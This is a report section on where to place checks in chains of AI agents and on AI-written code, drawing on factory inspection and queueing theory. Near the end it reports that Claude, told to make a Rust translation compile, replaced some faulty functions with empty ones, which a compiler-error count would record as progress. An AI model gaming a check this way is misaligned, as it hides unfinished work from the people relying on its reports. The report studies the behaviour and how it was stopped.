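Access to the problem raised accuracy by 23 to 39 points. The longer prompt didn't cause this gain, since Qwen3-14B solved only about 19 percent when the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank. Adding the messages of all the earlier agents, which contained the fault, made no clear difference for three of the models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points.

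Showing the problem only to the agent right after the fault raised Qwen3-14B from 20.8 to 53.3 percent, most of the way to 60 percent. This lengthened the text the chain processed by less than 7 percent.

The team also tried adding a reviewer to the faulty chain. With the two Qwen models, a reviewer that couldn't see the problem didn't change the outcome of any item. When the reviewer could see the problem, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher across the four models. That brought Qwen3-14B to about 82 percent, almost the same as one direct call, which suggests that the reviewer largely solved the problem from scratch instead of finding the fault. On chains without a fault, a reviewer that couldn't see the problem lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama.

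The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's chain also had no access to the filings. In the arm with no checks, the share of false figures that survived fell only from 66 to 61 percent during its review.

Repair changes how accuracy depends on the length of a chain. Suppose that each agent in a 12-agent chain spoils good work 5 percent of the time and repairs inherited errors with probability r. If g is the chance that the work is right before an agent receives it, the chance afterwards is:

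0.95g + r(1 − g)

If r is 0, this gives the yield product, and 54 percent of the results are right after 12 agents. If r is 0.1, 71 percent are right. In a longer chain, that share levels off at r/(r + 0.05), or two-thirds, instead of falling towards zero, because the agents then repair as many errors as they introduce.

The experiment doesn't measure r in ordinary work. The planted fault was always of the same kind and in the first message, and the problems were short enough to show in full to every agent. An agent that works from 400 pages of contracts can't reread them all at each step, and it can't repair a fault if the source is no longer available.

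### Loss at handoffs

For three of the four models, the chain did worse than one direct call even without a fault. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much of such a loss occurs at the handoffs. They ran each chain in two versions. In one, every agent after the first saw only the previous message, and in the other, it also saw the original problem. The model, division of work, agents' instructions and output limit were the same in both, so the difference in accuracy is the loss from the handoffs.

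The experiments covered 21 open-weight models and two sets of maths problems, with 200 problems for each combination. The largest loss in the main tests was 40.5 points, for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. In a four-agent chain, it solved 55.5 percent of one set when every agent saw the problem and 15.0 percent in the restricted version. One direct call solved 79.5 percent, so the handoffs account for nearly two-thirds of the 64.5-point gap between the direct call and the restricted chain.

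That result is the most extreme of 118 tests. The loss averaged 15 points when the first agent had to condense the problem into its quantities and the question, and 4 points when it had to restate the problem more fully. The newer Gemma 4 12B still lost 37 points in the four-agent chain.

Condensing a message can lose information even when no agent makes a mistake. Suppose that in a word problem, Ann has three more coins than Ben, Ben has twice as many as Carl, and Carl has five. An agent told to list the numerical quantities and the question might write "3, 2, 5; how many coins does Ann have?" An inspector who compared this list with the agent's instructions would accept it, but the next agent couldn't solve the problem from it. A check at a handoff therefore has to test whether the next agent can do its work from the message, as well as whether the message is accurate.

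A better instruction can prevent much of the loss from handoffs. In a three-agent chain with Gemma 3 12B, the loss was 36.5 points when an agent listed only the quantities and the question. It fell to 7.0 points when the researchers told the agent to include the relationships between the quantities too, and to 4.5 when the agent also wrote in prose. Adding the relationships reduced the loss for all nine models tested on that problem set. Like a poka-yoke device, the instruction costs almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to detect an error.

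When only one later agent can see the original problem again, accuracy depends on which agent it is. The team built chains in which the first agent's message to the second kept the necessary information, but the second agent's message to the third lost it. Showing the problem to the third agent helped more than showing it to the second with all seven models, on both problem sets. For Gemma 3 12B, showing it to the third agent recovered 23.5 of the 25 points available. Showing it to the second lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, because that agent's message still left out what the third agent needed. This differs from the usual factory advice to act as early as possible.

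Bu and colleagues wrote a rule that uses the agents' instructions to predict where a new chain will lose information, but it failed on chains they had set aside for testing. They therefore recommend measuring one agent at a time, by showing that agent the original problem and seeing how much the final accuracy improves. The results apply most directly to chains that pass on a single message, but many agent systems also pass on the task itself or a shared history.

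### Checking every step

A team can also avoid handoffs altogether by leaving the work with one model and checking its reasoning as it writes. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, did this for symbolic mathematics:

1. A program reads the model's text as it appears and picks out each completed equation that claims two expressions are equal.
2. It calculates both sides, substituting sample values for any variables.
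3. If the sides differ, it stops the model and deletes whatever came after the faulty equation.
4. It adds a note that the equation is wrong, without giving the correct one, and the model continues from there. It does this at most three times per problem.

They ran three open-weight models on 2,700 problems, five times each with and without the checks:

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
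|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

The checks lengthened the answers by only 6 to 7 percent. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, so the model wrote little after a faulty equation, and the program discarded an average of no more than 16 words or word fragments per answer. Under the square-root rule, the best interval is likewise very short when checks take almost no time.

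The gains are modest because the program checks each equation on its own. It would accept a correct calculation that answers the wrong question, and it can't check reasoning written in words. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers with a flagged equation and hardly changed among the rest. The smallest model gained least, partly because the checks covered fewer of its answers.

The final answer can also be right even when the program flags an equation. Without the checks, Qwen3-30B got 38 percent of its answers wrong, but the program would have flagged an equation in more than half. At least 15 percent of its answers must therefore have contained a flagged equation and still been correct. The model may have fixed the error later, the equation may not have affected the final answer, or the program may have flagged a correct equation.

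The experiment compared immediate checks with no checks, so it shows that immediate checks help but not that they are better than later ones. It also had no arm in which the model was told to redo steps chosen at random, which would have shown how much of the gain came from finding real errors.

Voting can serve as a check when no program can determine the right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, received the strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and gave the next move and the new positions. The system queried the model repeatedly until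 one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It completed the puzzle without an error.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If the winner has to be k votes ahead, the chance that all s moves are right is:

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

If the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves, it has practically no chance of completing the puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent.

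Voting works only if the errors don't repeat. In two test runs on 10,000 random positions, no position produced a wrong answer both times. Some positions in the full run were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce repeated errors, the system discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten of the very long answers was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 of the shorter ones, so length was an easy check that required no knowledge of the puzzle.

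The run doesn't show that a team has to vote on every move, because the team didn't try any other interval on the full puzzle. A vote repeats the work, so its cost grows with the length of the segment. Under the rollback theory, the shortest segment is then best, but its advantage is small when errors are rare. At one error in 1,000 moves and with the same lead, segments of ten moves cost less than 1 percent more than single moves under the cost formula of Meyerson and colleagues, while segments of 1,000 moves cost 2.7 times as much as single moves. The formula doesn't include any loss of accuracy when a model has to make many moves in one call.

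The puzzle also avoids the handoff problem, because the positions of the disks contain all the information the next agent needs, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Two answers can be compared exactly, which is much harder with two summaries of a contract.

### Teams with and without a coordinator

In some systems, several agents report to a coordinator, which acts as a shared checkpoint. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these teams with single agents and with independent teams. Members of an independent team work in parallel, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. The study also included two kinds of team whose members talk to each other. It tested 260 combinations of model, team type and benchmark, with matched limits on computation. The tasks covered finance, web research, office work, planning and software.

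Kim and colleagues report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents generated, rather than the increase in wrong results. The study also divided a team's failure rate by that of a single agent, and this ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent fails at 40 percent of its tasks, a ratio of 1.3 means the team fails at 52 percent.

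The value of a coordinator varied greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a single agent. On a planning task in Minecraft, they succeeded 28 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for independent teams and 57 percent for a single agent. On command-line tasks, teams with a coordinator scored 19 percent below a single agent and independent teams scored 2 percent above it, but the sample was only 20 tasks per combination.

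The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because a coordinator also divides up the work. In the planning task, it sometimes assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Agents on an independent team don't work from one another's output, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't describe how errors grow along a chain.

### How these results change the yield estimate

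People who use the yield product to predict how often a chain of AI agents will be right usually measure each agent's accuracy separately. Three of the product's assumptions fail in the experiments, and the failures don't all move the estimate in the same direction.

- **An error stays until a check removes it.** Later agents repair some errors and leave others out of the final result, so the product is too low.
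- **Correct work reaches the next agent intact.** If a team tests each agent with complete inputs, it misses what the handoffs lose, so the product is too high.
- **Errors are independent.** Errors that cluster in the same results make the product too low, as they do in a factory.

Singh and Pawar's results allow a rough test of whether false figures survived independently of one another. With no checks, 60.7 percent of the false figures survived. If each had survived independently, with two or three per report, about 11 percent of the reports would have been free of them. The actual share was 18.6 percent, so the surviving false figures were concentrated in fewer reports, possibly because some reports left out most of the figures.

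Repair and handoff loss can be added to the 12-agent chain, in which each agent is right 95 percent of the time. The rates of repair and loss here are illustrative, since none of the experiments measured them for ordinary work:

| Assumption | Final results that are right |
|---|---|
| Yield product alone | 54% |
| Each agent repairs 10% of inherited errors | 71% |
| 2% of handoffs lose a necessary fact | 43% |
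| Both | 64% |

The last row assumes that agents repair lost facts as often as other errors. If they can't see the source, they will repair fewer of them, and the true share will be lower.

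## What checking costs in capacity and time

So far, this report has assumed that each check uses a fixed amount of resources, such as 0.5 on the 12-stage line or 0.874 of a step for a check by GPT-6 Astra. That assumption is accurate only while the inspector has time to spare. Once units have to wait, each extra check also delays the units behind it, and the fixed amount doesn't include that delay.

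### The queue before an inspector

Suppose units reach one inspector at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The inspector can check an average of μ per hour, though individual checks vary randomly in length. The inspector's utilisation, the share of time spent checking, is then ρ = λ/μ.

Let P(n) be the share of time with n units waiting or under inspection. Over a long period, the number rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so λP(n) = μP(n + 1). Each P is therefore ρ times the one before it, which gives:

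average number of units with the inspector = ρ/(1 − ρ)

The average number of units waiting or being checked is 4 at 80 percent utilisation and 19 at 95 percent. If a check takes 10 minutes on average, a unit spends an average of 50 minutes with the inspector at 80 percent and 200 minutes at 95 percent. The higher utilisation would still look like an improvement in the accounts, because the same wages pay for more checks. Much of the wait comes from randomness. If every check took exactly 10 minutes, the average number of units would be 2.4 at 80 percent and 10 at 95 percent.

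When an inspector is near full capacity, one more unit delays many others. If the inspector is busy a fraction ρ of the time, each extra unit adds 1/(1 − ρ)² checking times to the total time units spend waiting and being checked. That is 25 checking times at 80 percent busy and 400 at 95 percent. Suppose that on the 12-stage line, delaying a unit by one checking time costs 0.01. A check priced at 0.5 then costs 0.75 at 80 percent busy and 4.5 at 95 percent, once the delay is included.

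The all-or-none rule no longer holds, as with inspectors on overtime. The added check after stage six saves 1.72 per unit before its own cost, so inspecting one more unit there is worthwhile only while utilisation is below 91 percent. Beyond that point, the factory should send some units on unchecked. *Optimal inspection policies for a manufacturing station* (1992) models an automated station as a queue to which some work returns, and the best policy there also depends on a threshold for queue length.

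The factory can also add inspection capacity. If a second inspector shared the work of one who was busy 95 percent of the time, the average number of units at inspection would fall from 19 to 1.2. In *Optimized Inspection Capacity for Out of Control Detection in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Tirkel weighs the cost of such capacity against the time a process spends out of control.

### The extra load from rework and false alarms

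Rejected units return for inspection after rework, which adds to the inspector's load. Suppose new units arrive at 90 percent of the rate the inspector can handle. If the inspector accepted every unit, an average of 9 units would be waiting or being inspected. If 5 percent of units are defective each time they are inspected, and the inspector makes no mistakes, each unit needs an average of 1/0.95 checks. This raises the inspector's utilisation to 94.7 percent and the average number of units waiting or being inspected to 18.

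The fallible inspector in the running example also rejects 5 percent of good units, which raises the utilisation to 98.6 percent and the average to 72. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would bring the average back to 18. The inspectors in See's experiment rejected 35 percent of acceptable parts. On this line they would accept only 62.5 percent of attempts, so their queue would grow without limit if new units arrived at more than 62.5 percent of their checking rate.

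Slower work can therefore reduce the load. *The Production of Service* (2026) treats this as a workflow design question, because longer processing needs more capacity but improves quality and reduces rework. Suppose a worker takes 4 percent longer on each attempt and raises the yield from 0.95 to 0.99. The time per finished unit falls slightly, from 1.053 to 1.051 times the original time per attempt, and the inspector has 4 percent fewer checks to make.

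### Inspecting before the slowest stage

The stage with the least capacity, called the bottleneck, limits the output of the whole line. Eliyahu Goldratt, who popularised this idea in his 1984 business novel *The Goal*, advised factories to inspect parts just before the bottleneck. If the bottleneck spends an hour on defective units, the line loses an hour of output, and the faster stages can't make up for it.

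Suppose stage 8 of the 12-stage line can process only 100 units a day, every other stage has spare capacity, and good units sell for 30 each. The factory scraps rejects and always has a final check.

| Added checks, after stages | Cost per good unit | Good units per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 54 | 371 |
| 4 and 8 | 20.6 | 66 | 621 |
| 7 | 21.0 | 77 | 697 |
| 4 and 7 | 20.7 | 77 | 719 |

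Cost per unit is lowest with checks after stages 4 and 8. Moving the second check to just before stage 8 adds less than 0.1 to that cost but raises output by 17 percent and profit by 16 percent. The factory then has to start 143 units a day instead of 123 to keep stage 8 supplied, so the earlier stages need enough capacity to handle the extra units.

The cost models leave out this gain because they set the cost of processing a unit at stage 8 to 1, however scarce that stage's time is. Penn and Raviv (2004), in *Optimizing the Quality Control Station Configuration*, instead chose the positions of the checks and the production rate together to maximise the expected profit of a line that scraps rejected units. Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, extended the approach to rework and measured profit per unit of time.

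If each unit earns a profit, the factory should speed up the line until some machine or inspector has no time to spare. The best rate is therefore always the highest rate that some stretch between checks can sustain. A line of 12 stages has at most 91 such rates, and the planner can try them all:

1. Calculate the highest rate that each possible stretch can sustain.
2. For each of these rates, discard the stretches that are too slow and use the shortest-route method to find the cheapest plan among the rest.
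3. Multiply the profit per unit by the rate, and keep the plan with the highest result.

Raviv's program solved lines of 1,000 machines in under 40 minutes.

Rework changes where the checks should go. Raviv's main model uses rollback, so a defect made just after the bottleneck can also use up the bottleneck's time. If stage 8, the bottleneck, is in a stretch with stages 7 and 9, 86 percent of passes succeed and the line finishes 86 units a day. With checks immediately before and after stage 8, it finishes 95.

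Inspectors can become the bottleneck. Raviv found that when longer stretches of the line took longer to inspect, the best response to slower inspection was to use more stations, each covering a shorter stretch. When every check took the same time, it was better to use fewer stations.

By the queue formula, a station running at full capacity would have an endless queue. Raviv therefore simulated lines that start a new unit only when they finish another. With random times like those in the formula, the lines reached 89 to 97 percent of their maximum output with an average of two units per station, and at least 99 percent with ten. A factory can thus keep its bottleneck busy and still limit unfinished work.

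### When people review code written by AI

A company can start more copies of an AI model much faster than it can train experienced reviewers. If models produce the work and people check it, the people are likely to become the bottleneck.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it into the main version. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of the developers' use of AI tools.

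The company met its goal in the tenth month. By April 2026, engineers were merging 2.31 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. To estimate how much AI contributed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools. They accounted for company-wide trends by using developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. With other methods, the estimated average increase after adoption ranged from 14 to 42 percent. The size is uncertain partly because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

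The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. By the queue formula, a reviewer who had been busy 45 percent of the available time would go from having 0.8 pull requests on hand to having 9. One who had been busy more than half the time couldn't keep up at all.

The company kept up mainly by having people review less:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
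|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Allowing for the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each human reviewer therefore seems to have had a nearly fixed capacity for careful review.

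Waiting times support this. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to merging. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of the work skipped careful human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging a change labelled as AI-written, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within a week. But they were 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

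These are weak tests of quality, because developers reverse or fix a change only after someone notices a problem. The researchers had no records of incidents and couldn't measure how hard the code would be to maintain. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects. In repositories from before 2022, adopting AI raised output by a statistically insignificant 12 percent, compared with 44 percent in newer ones.

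*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, to the release of finished software. The researchers combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of AI use. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters now use AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

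| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. For example, if the two had equal weight at one stage, doubling the code would raise the stage's output by 21 percent, and unlimited code by 26 percent.

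Review is only one possible bottleneck. Pull requests rose almost as much as commits, so most of the gap opens later, when developers review the changes, decide what to ship and prepare a release. Each release can contain any number of changes, so releases may also have grown larger. Demand may be another limit, since total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in four app marketplaces, although most of them had more new apps. The study covers little of the software that companies write for internal use, and it measures quality only indirectly.

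### When a test suite does the checking

A test suite is a set of programs that run software and check that it behaves as it should. A company can run more tests by adding computers, so the queue for tests is easier to shorten than the queue for a reviewer.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that relied heavily on one. Bun is a program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, which did the translation.

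Sumner supervised the work, which took 11 days and used about 50 automated workflows and up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. It added just over a million lines of code. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 63 working weeks to read them.

For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote it, two others looked for faults and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. They found errors that the compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, had accepted. Once the code compiled, the test suite could run its roughly 60,000 tests, which make more than a million comparisons. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms.

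The project suited this approach unusually well. The old program defined the correct behaviour, and its tests were in a third language, so they worked on both versions. A team building something new would first have to decide what counts as correct behaviour and write tests for it.

Even so, Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. The complete test suite had passed, so it can't have caught any of them. In one, a line that looked like a safety check also performed a step the feature needed. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users run, so the feature worked in test builds but failed for users. In another, a temporary value reduced the number of long file names the program could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. A third added a stray "r" to package names on the screen.

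The 19 faults are only those people had found by 8 July, eight weeks after the merge. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been running on the new version since 17 June, but Bun had released it only as a preview. Further security reviews and automated tests with unusual inputs have since led to more fixes, some of which may concern older faults.

When told to make the code compile, Claude also replaced some functions that had errors with empty ones. A system that only counted compiler errors would have recorded this as progress. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the replacements stopped within a few hours.

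### Tokens, money and delay in chains of AI agents

The Bun translation cost about $165,000 at the model developer's standard prices. The copies of Claude read about 113 tokens for every token they wrote, and most of the tokens they read were charged at the lower price for text the model has recently processed. Sumner doesn't report the cost of reviewing separately. If the writer, the two reviewers and the corrector each cost the same, reviewing would account for half of the spending on that cycle.

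At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19. These figures cover writing code as well as checking it, and exclude reviewers' time.

To isolate the time and tokens that checking uses, suppose each agent in a 12-agent chain takes one minute and has a 5 percent error rate. Assume also that a model checks the work perfectly, and that each check takes 50 seconds and uses 0.874 times as many tokens as a step.

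| Checks | Tokens, compared with no checks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 12 minutes |
| One every three steps | 1.51 | 18 minutes |
| One after every step | 1.97 | 23 minutes |
| Two at once after every step | 2.89 | 23 minutes |
| One after every step, while the next agent starts work | 2.01 | 14 minutes |

Running two checks in parallel costs more than running one but takes no longer. Letting the next agent start before the check finishes avoids most of the delay and wastes few tokens, because most work passes the check. This is safe only if the system can undo whatever the next agent has done. When an ordinary program can do the checking, it is far cheaper and faster than an agent, as in the mathematics experiment by Elimelech and colleagues.

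If a person also has to approve the result, the wait for that person can be much longer than the chain's running time. Quick automatic checks are then most useful just before the human review, as Goldratt advised for any bottleneck. Suppose 20 percent of submitted changes, counting resubmissions, are faulty, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes is busy 95 percent of the time. With a program that catches 80 percent of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good ones, the reviewer would be busy 80 percent of the time for the same finished output. The average number of changes waiting or under review would fall from 19 to 4.
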